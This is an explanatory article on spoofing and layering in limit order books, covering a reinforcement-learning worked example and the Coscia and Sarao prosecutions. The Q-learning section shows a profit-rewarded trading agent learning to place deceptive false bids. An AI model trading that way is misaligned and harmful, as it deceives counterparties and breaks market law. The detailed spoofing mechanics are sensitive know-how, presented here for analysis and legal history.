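# Market manipulation learned by reinforcement-learning trading agents

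## Order books, spoofing and traders that learn

Market manipulation is conduct that pushes a price away from where ordinary supply and demand would put it, or that deceives other traders about that supply and demand. For most of its history, a person had to think of the scheme, and many of the laws against it depend on what that person intended. Programs now do much of the trading on electronic exchanges, and researchers have used reinforcement learning (RL) to train some of them to find their own way of trading by trial and error. A program trained only to make a profit can learn to trade in ways that would be illegal if a person chose them. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes one that learned spoofing, the placing of orders that the trader means to cancel, in a simulated stock market. The futures traders Michael Coscia and Navinder Sarao, by contrast, were prosecuted after each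 deliberately commissioned a program to spoof.

### The limit order book

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), ranked by price. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. If an order already waiting on the other side meets that price, the two trade at once. Otherwise, the new order joins the book and stays there until it trades or its owner cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades at the best prices available. At each price, the oldest order trades first.

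Part of an order can trade immediately while the rest waits in the book. In an example from *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), a buyer offers up to \$24.08 a share for 2,000 Microsoft shares. Waiting sellers supply 1,700 at their own prices, between \$24.069 and \$24.08, and the bid for the remaining 300 becomes the highest in the book.

The highest bid is called the best bid, and the lowest ask is called the best ask. The gap between the two is the spread, and their average is the mid-price. Anyone who buys with a market order and immediately sells with another loses the spread. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, which are one cent for most US stocks.

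Traders routinely cancel limit orders. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) cites a finding by Hautsch and Huang that traders cancelled about 95 per cent of limit orders in a sample of Nasdaq data from 2010. A bid left unchanged while news arrives may be filled at an outdated price, so traders keep withdrawing and replacing their orders. A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence of misconduct.

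### Reading the balance of bids and asks

When far more shares are waiting on the bid side than on the ask side, traders expect the next price change to be upward. The usual measure is order imbalance, which is shares bid minus shares offered, divided by the sum of the two. It approaches −1 when asks make up nearly the whole book and +1 when bids do.

Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested the version of order imbalance that counts only the orders at the best bid and the best ask. Using data from all of 2014 on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, they fitted a curve for each stock that converts the imbalance into a probability that the mid-price will next move up. They then compared the curve's forecasts of direction, on data held back from the fitting, with those of a model that ignores the imbalance. The curve did about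 50 to 60 per cent better for stocks priced below \$50, where a one-cent tick is coarse relative to the price, and about 10 to 30 per cent better for stocks above \$100. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports similar evidence from the ordinary market in a token, W, and a futures contract on it whose tick is ten times finer. The futures price moved within the token's wider spread, and its position there had a correlation of 0.94 with the token's order imbalance.

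*Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) reports that the average move to the next price change is well below the spread, even in very lopsided books. A trader who simply bought whenever bids outweighed asks would therefore usually pay more in spread than they gained from the move.

These studies measured ordinary order flow, and they do not establish what happens when someone adds a false order. There is a further gap. The imbalance that Gould and Bonart tested does not change at all when a bid arrives below the best one. A manipulator who hides there needs an audience that looks deeper into the book, and such an audience seems to exist. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, quote the US futures regulator's observation that many market participants weigh the total of bids against the total of offers. *RL-Exec* (2025), a study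 of automated selling, gives the matching formula, here in shorter notation:

$$I_n = \frac{B_n - A_n}{B_n + A_n}$$

where *Bₙ* is the number of shares at the *n* best bid prices and *Aₙ* the number at the *n* best ask prices.

### A false bid, step by step

Take an invented stock with three prices on each side of the book, and a trader who holds 100 shares that cost \$10.00 each.

| Side | Price | Shares before | Shares after the false bid |
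|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | \$10.07 | 300 | 300 |
| Ask | \$10.06 | 400 | 400 |
| Best ask | \$10.05 | 300 | 300 |
| Best bid | \$10.00 | 300 | 300 |
| Bid | \$9.99 | 400 | 4,400 |
| Bid | \$9.98 | 300 | 300 |

Before the false bid there are 1,000 shares on each side, and the three-level imbalance is zero. The trader then bids for 4,000 shares at \$9.99, one tick below the best bid, which raises the imbalance to (5,000 − 1,000) / 6,000, or 0.67. Traders who watch all three levels expect the price to rise and want to buy first, so they outbid one another inside the spread until the best bid reaches \$10.03. The trader sells the 100 shares at that price and cancels the false bid. The sale brings in \$1,003 instead of \$1,000, a profit of \$3 before fees, and a program can repeat the cycle all day. The buyers are left with shares for which the next genuine bid is \$10.00.

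The trader's risk is that the false order for 4,000 shares will execute. Until the others raise their bids, only 700 genuine shares stand ahead of it, and a large enough market order to sell would go through them and leave the trader owning stock it did not want. A false order is safer further from the front of the queue. In the model of *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), conditions favour spoofing when the false order has little chance of execution and the genuine order is large relative to the depth of the book. This fits evidence from actual trading on the Korea Exchange, whose records identify individual accounts. Wang and colleagues summarise work by Lee and others showing that investors there placed orders with little chance of trading in order to create an imbalance in the order book.

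### What counts as manipulation

Congress banned spoofing on US futures and swaps markets in the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act. The official text, GovInfo's *Prohibited transactions*, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Whether an order is spoofing therefore depends on the trader's intent when placing it. In May 2013 guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, gave examples of spoofing, including the use of multiple bids or offers to create an appearance of false market depth. It also confirmed that cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful.

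Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at different prices on one side of the book. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), the orders are meant to give the impression that liquidity has increased, and the trader then cancels or changes them. In the example above, a layering trader might have split the 4,000 shares into orders at \$9.99, \$9.98 and \$9.97.

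Benchmark manipulation uses real trades. Many contracts pay out according to a reference price, such as the day's closing price, so a trader with a large position in them can profit by moving that price, even if the trades that move it lose money. For example, if a contract pays on the closing price of 100,000 barrels of oil, a trader who overpays by \$400 in the last minutes and raises the close by one cent gains \$1,000 on the contract. The CFTC noted in the same guidance that price reporting agencies may calculate an index from transactions within a set time window, and that traders can disrupt those windows just as they can a market's official closing period.

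In pump-and-dump trading, a trader raises the price by buying and then sells at the higher price. The older form of the scheme also uses false rumours, but only the trading matters here. Its profit depends on price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, which is permanent if it stays and temporary if it affects only that trade. If selling lowers the price as much as buying raised it, the round trip earns nothing. The scheme therefore needs an asymmetry, such as other traders who see the rise and join in. It also leaves different traces from spoofing. Byrd cites an experiment by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing, whose false orders never become trades.

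Wash trading is the last of the standard forms of manipulation. Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse*, an industry education page, defines it as deliberately making trades that leave ownership unchanged, which sends false signals about price and volume. In the simplest case, a trader buys from another account they control. The section of US law that bans spoofing also bans these "wash sales".

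### How a reinforcement learner finds a strategy

At each step, an RL program, or agent, observes a state, which describes its situation. A trading agent's state might record whether it holds shares and whether it has orders in the book. The agent then takes an action, such as buying, bidding, cancelling or waiting, and receives a numerical reward, here usually a profit or loss. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

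A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar one step away is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar two steps away is worth 81 cents. An agent with a factor near zero pursues immediate rewards, while one with a factor near one can accept a cost now for a gain several steps later.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the most common methods. The agent keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses the best-looking actions from then on. After every step it corrects that estimate:

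$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, *a′* is any action available in that state, and *γ* is the discount factor. The "max" term is the best value the agent currently expects from the new state. The bracketed expression is the difference between the value this step suggests and the old estimate. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the agent corrects in one update.

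We can apply the rule to the trader with 100 shares, using *α* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.9 and initial estimates of zero. The agent can sell at once for a profit of zero, or post the large bid, for which the exchange charges 10 cents. If it posts the bid, the others raise theirs, and it can then sell and cancel its bid for a profit of \$3. On the first attempt, only the fee affects the estimate for posting the bid, which falls to −0.05. The sale then raises the estimate for selling into raised bids to 1.50. On the second attempt, the update for posting the bid includes this higher value, so its estimate becomes −0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.10 + 0.9 × 1.50 + 0.05), or 0.60. With repetition it approaches 2.60, compared with zero for selling at once, so the agent learns to spoof. Its reward included only profit and fees, and its estimates contain no information about why the other traders raised their bids.

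An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never have posted the false bid again, because after the first attempt its estimate was −0.05, against zero for selling at once. Learners therefore explore. Under *ε*-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random in a fraction *ε* of its steps. Under Boltzmann exploration, it picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's estimate. With these two choices, the false bid still has a 49 per cent chance of being picked after the first try, and about 93 per cent once its estimate has settled at 2.60. When there are too many possible states to list in a table, designers use a neural network to estimate the values.

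### Simulated markets and the traders in them

The toy calculation assumes that other traders respond to the false bid, and its result depends on that assumption. Recorded market data cannot show this response, because the recorded orders stay the same whatever a new trader does. Byrd points out that public records are also anonymous, so nobody can reconstruct one trader's sequence of orders from them. Researchers therefore use agent-based simulation, an artificial market in which many programmed traders interact and prices result from their orders. They place the trader under study among background traders, a few types of which recur.

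- **Zero-intelligence traders** have a private view of what the stock is worth and bid or offer at a random distance from it. They generate ordinary order flow. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, they may accept a good price that is already on offer but otherwise ignore the book.
- **Value traders** also have a private valuation. They buy when the market price is below it and sell when the price is above, which pulls the price back towards what they think the stock is worth.
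- **Order-imbalance traders** forecast the next short-term move from the balance of bids and asks, and they are the natural victims of a spoofer.

Wang and colleagues replace the imbalance rule with a more elaborate one. Their "heuristic belief learning" traders look at which recent orders traded and which did not, estimate the chance that an order at each price would succeed, and choose the price with the best expected gain. The spoofer follows a fixed program that keeps a false bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid, while everybody else trades single shares. It can also react infinitely fast, which removes the risk a real spoofer runs that the false bid will trade.

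Whether spoofing is profitable in a simulation depends heavily on how many of the background traders read the order book, which the researcher normally decides. To test whether spoofing would drive traders away from the book, Wang and colleagues let the background traders choose between reading it and ignoring it, then looked for mixtures in which no trader could do better by switching. Without a spoofer, traders preferred to read the book in a range of market conditions, and this made prices more accurate. With a spoofer, fewer traders read the book, and the total gains from trade shrank. In that model, some traders kept reading the book even though they knew it contained spoof orders, because the information in the genuine orders was still valuable enough.

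### Specifying the strategy or only the goal

A false bid works the same way whoever designs the trader, but designers differ in how much of the trading they specify. Coscia and Sarao specified the strategy. Each had a programmer write software that would place certain orders and cancel or move them before they were filled. Wang and colleagues also specified the strategy of their spoofer, which they built for research. Byrd specified a goal, profit after trading costs, and a list of actions the agent could take, and the agent learned through training what sequence to take them in. Learned manipulation is manipulative trading that an agent arrives at through such training, without being told to manipulate.

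When someone commissions a spoofing program, an investigator can look for the instruction to cancel in its code and for the messages requesting it. A Q-learning trader's code contains the update rule, the reward and the list of actions, but the spoofing appears only in the estimates produced by training. The designer still decides what the agent can observe, which market it trains in and what it can do there, and these choices matter. An agent that can send only market orders, for example, cannot place a false bid, however much its reward would favour one.

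## Michael Coscia: a spoofing program built to order

Michael Coscia had been a registered commodities trader since 1988 and owned a small firm, Panther Energy Trading, in Red Bank, New Jersey. In August 2011 he began trading futures with two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which the programmer Jeremiah Park had designed for him. According to the CFTC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia*, he spoofed from 8 August to 18 October 2011 and made a net profit of about \$1.4 million. In 2015 he became the first person convicted by a US jury under the Dodd–Frank ban on spoofing.

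Park was a witness at that trial, whereas prosecutors later put Sarao's programmer on trial. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) recounts Park's testimony in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the opinion in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction. Park said Coscia had wanted the programs to act "like a decoy", with large orders that would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia hoped to "get a reaction from the other algorithms".

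### One trade in 609 milliseconds

The programs paired a small order, which Coscia wanted to fill, with several much larger ones on the other side of the book. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him for doing this in oil futures on ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), a cycle could start only if the best bid and ask had stayed constant for a minimum time, the spread was wide enough, and the quantities waiting at the best prices were within set limits. Prosecutors alleged that the programs sometimes tested the market first with a "ping order" for a single contract (U.S. Attorney's Office, *High-Frequency Trader Indicted For Manipulating Commodities Futures Markets*).

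The FCA reconstructed one cycle in Brent crude. When it began, the best bid was \$115.86 a barrel and the best ask was \$115.88. A lot is one futures contract for 1,000 barrels.

| Milliseconds | What the program did | Lots | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Placed a small bid | 17 | \$115.86 |
| 23 | Placed a large ask | 122 | \$115.89 |
| 122 | Placed a large ask | 85 | \$115.88 |
| 231 | Placed a large ask | 54 | \$115.87 |
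| 232–234 | Bought through the small bid | 17 | \$115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled all three large asks | 261 | – |
| 294 | Placed a small ask | 17 | \$115.88 |
| 316 | Placed a large bid | 99 | \$115.82 |
| 423 | Placed a large bid | 88 | \$115.83 |
| 550 | Placed a large bid | 122 | \$115.86 |
| 579 | Sold through the small ask | 17 | \$115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled all three large bids | 309 | – |

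The large asks made it look as if a heavy seller had arrived and was lowering its price. Others who wanted to sell became willing to accept \$115.86, and they sold to Coscia's small bid at that price. By the time the program cancelled the large asks, the best ask had dropped to \$115.86. The program then offered its 17 lots at \$115.88 and placed three large bids, which led buyers to pay that price. Coscia made two cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels, or \$340.

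A trader could have earned the same spread honestly by leaving a bid and an ask in the book and waiting for others to accept them. Coscia used the large orders to shorten the wait.

The third order on each side carried the most risk because it went inside the spread, at a better price than any other order on that side, and so was first in line to trade. The spoofer that Wang and colleagues simulated avoids this risk by keeping its false bid one tick below the best bid. Coscia relied on speed instead, leaving the ask for 54 lots in the book for 34 milliseconds and the bid for 122 lots for 43 milliseconds. Xintong Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, still uses this trade to illustrate what the simulated spoofer does.

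The program often repeated the pattern hundreds of times a day. According to the trial evidence, it placed more than 450,000 large orders over the ten weeks. Its profit averaged about \$3 per large order.

### Who reacted to the orders

The average displayed order in Brent was for two lots. The FCA found that Coscia's large orders typically made up 75 per cent of everything within five ticks of the best prices. If those large orders are all asks, bids can make up at most one-quarter of the total, so the order imbalance is −0.5 or lower however the genuine orders are split between bids and asks.

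Some of the firms trading against Coscia took order imbalance into account. Jonathan Eddy of the investment firm D.E. Shaw testified that its program did, and that it placed a sell order after several large asks had appeared at falling prices. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2021), an opinion on a later appeal, also cites Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies, which lost \$10,000 in an hour. He said each very large order would "induce this specific strategy to trade on the opposite side". At least one significant participant withdrew from ICE because of Coscia's trading.

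This evidence shows real programs responding to false orders in a real book, which the studies of ordinary order flow could not show. It is limited, though, because it comes from prosecution witnesses whose firms had lost money, and because nobody measured what the same programs would have done without the false orders. The FCA found no significant impact on the price of ICE products, only small movements that Coscia exploited before they faded.

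### Why the cancellation rules mattered

To convict Coscia of spoofing, the jury had to find that he intended to cancel the large orders at the moment he placed them. A trader who cancels by hand can claim to have had a change of mind. Coscia's programs followed rules fixed before the first order went out. They cancelled the large orders

- when a set time had passed, about 300 milliseconds for a whole sequence in Brent;
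- when the small order had filled completely; or
- as soon as any large order had partly filled.

The last rule is the hardest to explain as honest trading. Someone who wanted to sell 261 lots would leave the rest in the book after selling the first ten, but Coscia's program withdrew everything. A partial fill of the small order did not trigger any cancellation of the large ones.

The program canceled the large orders if the small order filled or if any large order began to fill, and if neither happened, they expired. So a large order could trade in full only if another trader took all of it before the program reacted. Hank Bessembinder, a financial markets expert who testified for the government, showed the jury an order log in which this had happened. The program had sent two cancellations milliseconds after the order filled, and both came back with an error because the order no longer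 existed. Some of the few large orders that did trade were therefore orders that the program was trying to cancel.

### What the order records showed

Compliance staff and data analysts from ICE and CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchanges, compared what happened to Coscia's large and small orders. The FCA made its own comparison for Brent.

| Market and measure | Small orders | Large orders |
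|---|---|---|
| CME, filled | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| ICE, traded | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Brent on ICE, filled completely | 44.5% | 0.1% |
| Brent on ICE, filled completely or in part | 63% | 3.5% |

The witnesses found the gap between the two columns strange. A low fill rate alone would have proved little. John Redman, ICE's director of compliance, said that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only person his team had examined in that period who cancelled small and large orders at completely different rates.

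The partial-fill rule is also visible in the FCA's figures, even without the code. The program cancelled the remainder of about 97 per cent of the large Brent orders that traded at all, compared with about 29 per cent of the small ones.

Another exhibit counted how often traders cancelled large orders after a small order on the other side had traded. Coscia did so 14,563 times on ICE in about two months, compared with 671 times for everyone else combined. The 96 per cent figure in the 2017 opinion comes from these counts, but the opinion describes it too broadly, as his share of all Brent cancellations.

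### Coscia's explanation

Coscia denied that the large orders were false. Anyone could have traded with them while they were in the book, and some traders did. In a CFTC deposition before his trial, he said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had wanted a program that made the market lopsided. At trial he said he did not mind whether his large or small orders filled, and sometimes did not know which had. When asked in the deposition why only the large orders had a rule to stop them filling, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

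Bessembinder tested the claim of indifference against the results. If Coscia had not cared which side traded, the two sides should have traded in roughly equal amounts, but more than ten times as many contracts traded through the small orders as through the large ones. More than 60 per cent of his orders were large, compared with about a quarter of one per cent for other high-frequency traders. He cancelled just over 97 per cent of his large orders within a second, while the other traders cancelled just under 35 per cent of theirs.

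The jury convicted Coscia of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud after deliberating for about an hour, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market*. In July 2016 Judge Harry Leinenweber sentenced him to three years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had sought prison time, arguing that traders would "think twice" if they risked more than a civil case, according to the office's *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market* (2016).

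Regulators had already penalized the same trading in July 2013. Coscia and Panther agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay the CFTC a \$1.4 million penalty, give up \$1.4 million in profits and stop trading for a year. The FCA imposed a penalty of \$903,176 for trading on ICE that made \$279,920 in six weeks, and CME imposed a fine of \$800,000. Risk.net's *High-frequency trader fined \$3.1 million for market manipulation* puts the total fines at \$3.1 million.

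### Was the law too vague?

On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban on spoofing was unconstitutionally vague. US law does not allow a conviction under a criminal statute that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that lets the authorities enforce it arbitrarily.

Coscia argued that the statute had not given him fair notice of what it banned. It puts "spoofing" in quotation marks and refers to what is "commonly known to the trade" under that name. Congress, he said, had evidently assumed that the industry had an agreed definition, and it had none. He also pointed out that there was almost no legislative history and no CFTC rule, and that the commission's guidance on spoofing came out in May 2013, more than a year and a half after he had stopped. The court replied that the statute defines spoofing in parentheses and that a trader needed nothing more. The wash-sale ban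 in the same section has no such definition and does depend on trade usage.

Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. He argued that nothing tangible separated his supposed intent from theirs, so prosecutors could charge whomever they liked. The law firm Davis Polk's note on the ruling, *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, mentions similar criticism from others in the industry that the definition of spoofing could catch many kinds of legitimate trading.

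The court answered first that a person whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot complain that the law might be unclear for somebody else, and that the law clearly covered a program designed to cancel large orders whenever they risked being filled. It also held that the intent requirement limits prosecutors, who can bring charges only if they believe a jury will find that the defendant meant to cancel the order when placing it.

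Some lawful orders also have cancellation built in. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, is cancelled unless it can trade in full immediately. Ripple distinguished such orders from Coscia's because a trader who places one wants it to trade if the condition is met, while Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. Coscia's lawyers objected that this merely separated an intent to fill in some circumstances from an intent to cancel in some circumstances. The objection to the court's wording is fair, because Coscia's cancellations also depended on conditions. But his conditions covered every outcome, including the large order starting to fill. A rule with fewer cancellation triggers would be a harder case, and the opinion does not settle how few would make it lawful.

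The fraud counts also raised the question of whether an order that anyone can accept deceives anybody. The court held that Coscia's deception was to create the impression of a moving market with orders he meant to cancel. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the court later rejected a related argument from other convicted spoofers, who said their counterparties had received exactly what they paid for.

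On intent, the appeal judges asked only whether any rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, and Judge Ripple conceded that no single item necessarily proved spoofing. Coscia later filed a second motion for a new trial, based partly on exchange data he had obtained after the first. The data indicated errors in one of the summary exhibits, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary, *U.S. v. Coscia*. He also argued that prosecutors had since charged other traders with similar conduct, so he was not the outlier they had described. The court ruled against him in 2021.

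### If a trained policy had sent the same orders

Suppose Coscia had asked Park for a Q-learning agent rewarded for profit, and the trained agent had sent exactly the orders that Park's program sent in 2011. The exchange records would be identical, so Redman could have presented the same fill rates and Dermenchyan described the same losses. An analyst could still have found the partial-fill rule in the Brent figures.

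Park, however, would have had no request for a decoy to report and no cancellation rules in the code to explain to the jury. Investigators with a saved copy of the policy could have tested it on thousands of partly filled orders and counted how often it cancelled the rest. That would have been good evidence of what the policy did, but it would not have shown that anyone had asked for that behavior.

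The order statistics would also have proved less about Coscia if he had used a trained agent. At trial, they contradicted his claim that he did not care which orders filled, and they matched instructions he had given. With a trained agent, they would show that the policy favoured small fills and avoided large ones, but not whether its owner knew. "That's just how it was programmed" was a poor answer from Coscia, who had asked for a decoy, but the owner of a trained agent might truthfully say much the same thing.

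ICE detected the layering with a monitoring tool, and Coscia stopped using the programs when he learned of the exchange's concerns. If the owner of a trading agent received the same warning and left the agent running, the owner could no longer claim not to know what it was doing. A prosecutor would then have a person's decision to put before a jury, as in Coscia's case.

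## Navinder Sarao and the programmer who was tried

Unlike Coscia, Navinder Sarao went on spoofing for about five years after an exchange first questioned his trading. He worked alone in west London, often from his bedroom in his parents' house, and mostly traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) worth \$50 times the S&P 500 share index. Its smallest price move, or tick, is a quarter of an index point, or \$12.50 a contract. Traders can see the ten best prices on each side of the order book.

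### A program that kept its distance

Sarao began asking programmers for help in January 2009. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes his emails to the first of them. He wanted to "spoof" the market down whenever he was short, meaning he would gain if the price fell. The early versions of the program were too slow, and he complained that other traders kept filling his spoof orders, which was costing him "too much money".

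In June 2009 Sarao asked the company that supplied his trading software for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it, and for a way to enter several orders at different prices with one click. He also wanted the rest of a large order cancelled as soon as any part of it traded, the rule that Coscia found so hard to explain. By November he had a program that placed asks three, four, five and six ticks above the best ask.

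The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao used the program. It typically placed four to six sell orders at once, one tick apart, with the nearest at least three or four ticks above the best ask. These orders averaged 504 contracts each, while other traders' orders averaged seven. Whenever the best ask moved, the program moved the whole block by the same amount, usually within half a second. The orders therefore stayed out of buyers' reach when the price rose and kept up the pressure when it fell. On the 12 days that the CFTC examined most closely, Sarao cancelled over 99 per cent of these orders before any part had traded, compared with under 49 per cent for other traders' orders of similar size.

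At 11:00 a.m. Chicago time on 4 May 2010, the best ask was 1,172.50. The program offered 600 contracts at each of 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. Over the next 12 minutes it changed each order 152 times. None of the orders traded, and Sarao then cancelled them all. He ran the program 31 times that day.

While it was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a slightly lower price. After he switched it off, the price usually recovered over two or three minutes, and he bought contracts and sold them as it rose. On 4 May he bought and sold 65,015 contracts for a net profit of \$876,823, which is \$13.49 a contract, or just over one tick.

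Coscia relied on withdrawing his false orders within milliseconds, but Sarao could leave his in the book for an hour or more, because nobody could buy from them until all the cheaper asks had gone. Orders that far back could mislead only traders who looked beyond the best prices, but those traders would easily notice orders as large as his. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) reports that consultants to the investigation analyzed sample days in April and May 2010. They found that sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000 contracts when the program was on, compared with an average imbalance of about 500 contracts when it was off.

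Because Sarao kept switching the program on and off, his case allows a comparison that Coscia's did not. An academic expert who reviewed the data for the investigation concluded that the price typically fell while the program was active and rebounded when it stopped. This was not a controlled test, because Sarao chose when to run the program, and a good trader would tend to choose moments when the price was about to turn anyway. But he activated it 3,653 times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), and chance is unlikely to explain a pattern that held over so many cycles.

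### Orders placed by hand

Sarao added other false orders with his mouse. Some were for exactly 188 or 289 contracts, usually sell orders placed two or three ticks from the best ask, and he typically cancelled them within two seconds. On the 12 days the CFTC cited, he placed 1,728 such sell orders, almost 80 per cent of them while the layering program was running. They briefly increased the existing imbalance in the order book.

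He also entered orders for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the CME accepted in the E-mini. He placed them at the best bid or ask, with a smaller genuine order on the other side, much as Coscia's program had done. On 3 March 2014 he bid for 2,000 contracts at 1,839.25 and, within a fifth of a second, offered 169 at 1,839.50. He sold 20 of the 169 and cancelled the large bid. About three seconds later he posted the same bid again, sold the remaining 149 within a millisecond, and cancelled the bid half a second after placing it.

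When exchanges asked about his cancellations, Sarao told them he did everything by hand. In July 2010 he wrote to Eurex, a German exchange, that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time". In 2014 he told Britain's FCA that he was "an old school point and click prop trader" who only rarely placed orders that moved with the market. By then the layering program had placed nearly 20,000 such orders, and he later admitted that this answer was false. Hiding from regulators how much he used the program weakened any claim that it had an innocent purpose.

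### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The layering program ran about 14 times that day, for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. The table shows the two runs that the complaints describe in detail, and the orders Sarao placed by hand, alongside what happened in the market.

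| Chicago time | Sarao | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20–9:26 | Ran the program with four sell orders, 2,100 contracts in all | E-mini fell 0.39% |
| 11:17 | Switched it on again with five sell orders, 3,000 contracts | – |
| 12:33 | Began adding orders for 188 and 289 contracts by hand | – |
| 1:13 | Added a sixth order, making 3,600 contracts | – |
| 1:40 | Cancelled all six, none having traded | E-mini was down 3.61% since 11:17 |
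| 1:41–1:44 | Was still using manual orders | E-mini fell 3% |
| 1:45 | Stopped the manual orders | E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, and the CME paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:00 | – | Most shares had recovered |

During the program's long run, his layered orders were worth between \$170 million and just over \$200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. At 1:40 they were nearly as large as all the bids in the book combined. He also placed 135 sell orders by hand, for 32,046 contracts in total, and cancelled 132 of them. He made \$879,018 that day.

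The CFTC claimed in *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) that Sarao's conduct contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. The authorities argued that he had helped to build an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that this imbalance was among the causes. They did not accuse him of causing the crash single-handedly, and Aitan Goelman, the CFTC's enforcement director, said he did not think anyone could say that one individual had caused it.

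The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had placed the emphasis elsewhere in their joint report of 2010. They traced the crash to a mutual fund's computer-driven sale of a large number of E-mini contracts (Fortune, 2015). Reuters identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Buyers had to absorb the roughly 75,000 contracts the fund was selling, but nobody bought the 3,600 in Sarao's layered orders. Until Sarao's arrest in April 2015, US regulators had never alleged that manipulation played any part in the crash.

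The academics Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later analyzed detailed order data for the day. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash and found the joint report's account consistent with the data.

The sequence of events supports them up to a point. The steepest fall began about a minute after Sarao had switched the layering program off. On other days, the price recovered at that point. He had also run the program for about as long on other days without a crash, for 254 minutes on 5 May 2010 and 275 minutes on 28 January 2011, so layering on this scale was clearly not enough by itself to cause one. But he was still placing large orders by hand until 1:45, and buyers frightened off by the imbalance during the previous two hours would not necessarily have returned as soon as it eased. Neither the timing nor the comparison with other days rules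 out that he contributed to the crash, and there is no way to measure how much by rerunning the afternoon without him.

His own admissions do not settle his role in the crash either. In his plea agreement, he admitted the size of his orders on 6 May but not a role in the crash. In a proposed settlement of the civil case, he did admit the allegations in the CFTC's complaint, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). But a defendant has no special knowledge of why a whole market fell, only of what he did himself.

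### Forty million dollars or thirteen

Both complaints put Sarao's profits at about \$40 million. That figure covers all his E-mini trading, although press reports have often treated it as the proceeds of spoofing. On 4 August 2011, for example, he made \$4.1 million on fewer than 17,000 contracts bought and sold, or roughly \$245 a contract. That is nearly 20 ticks, compared with about one tick on 4 May 2010. The E-mini fell more than 13 points during just one of the program's runs on 4 August, and he probably made much of that day's profit by betting that it would fall.

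In the plea agreement, Sarao admitted gaining at least \$12.87 million from trading against his own false orders.

| Technique | Use admitted | Gain admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Layering program | 3,653 activations, 19,888 orders | \$9.67 million |
| Program that kept an order last in the queue | 758 activations, 2,136 orders | \$1.32 million |
| 2,000-contract orders placed by hand | 802 orders | \$1.88 million |

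The last two rows exclude occasions when he was using a technique from a row above, so no profit is counted twice. He also admitted to placing large false orders in the book by hand, but the agreement lists no separate gain from them.

### The plea and the sentence

Britain extradited Sarao on 7 November 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Two days later, he pleaded guilty in Chicago to two of the 22 counts in the indictment, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The fraud count covered the whole scheme from January 2009 to April 2014. The spoofing count covered only the morning of 10 March 2014, when he left five sell orders of 300 contracts each in the book for nearly an hour and a half. The spoofing ban took effect only in July 2011, so prosecutors could not have used it to charge him for his orders on the day of the flash crash.

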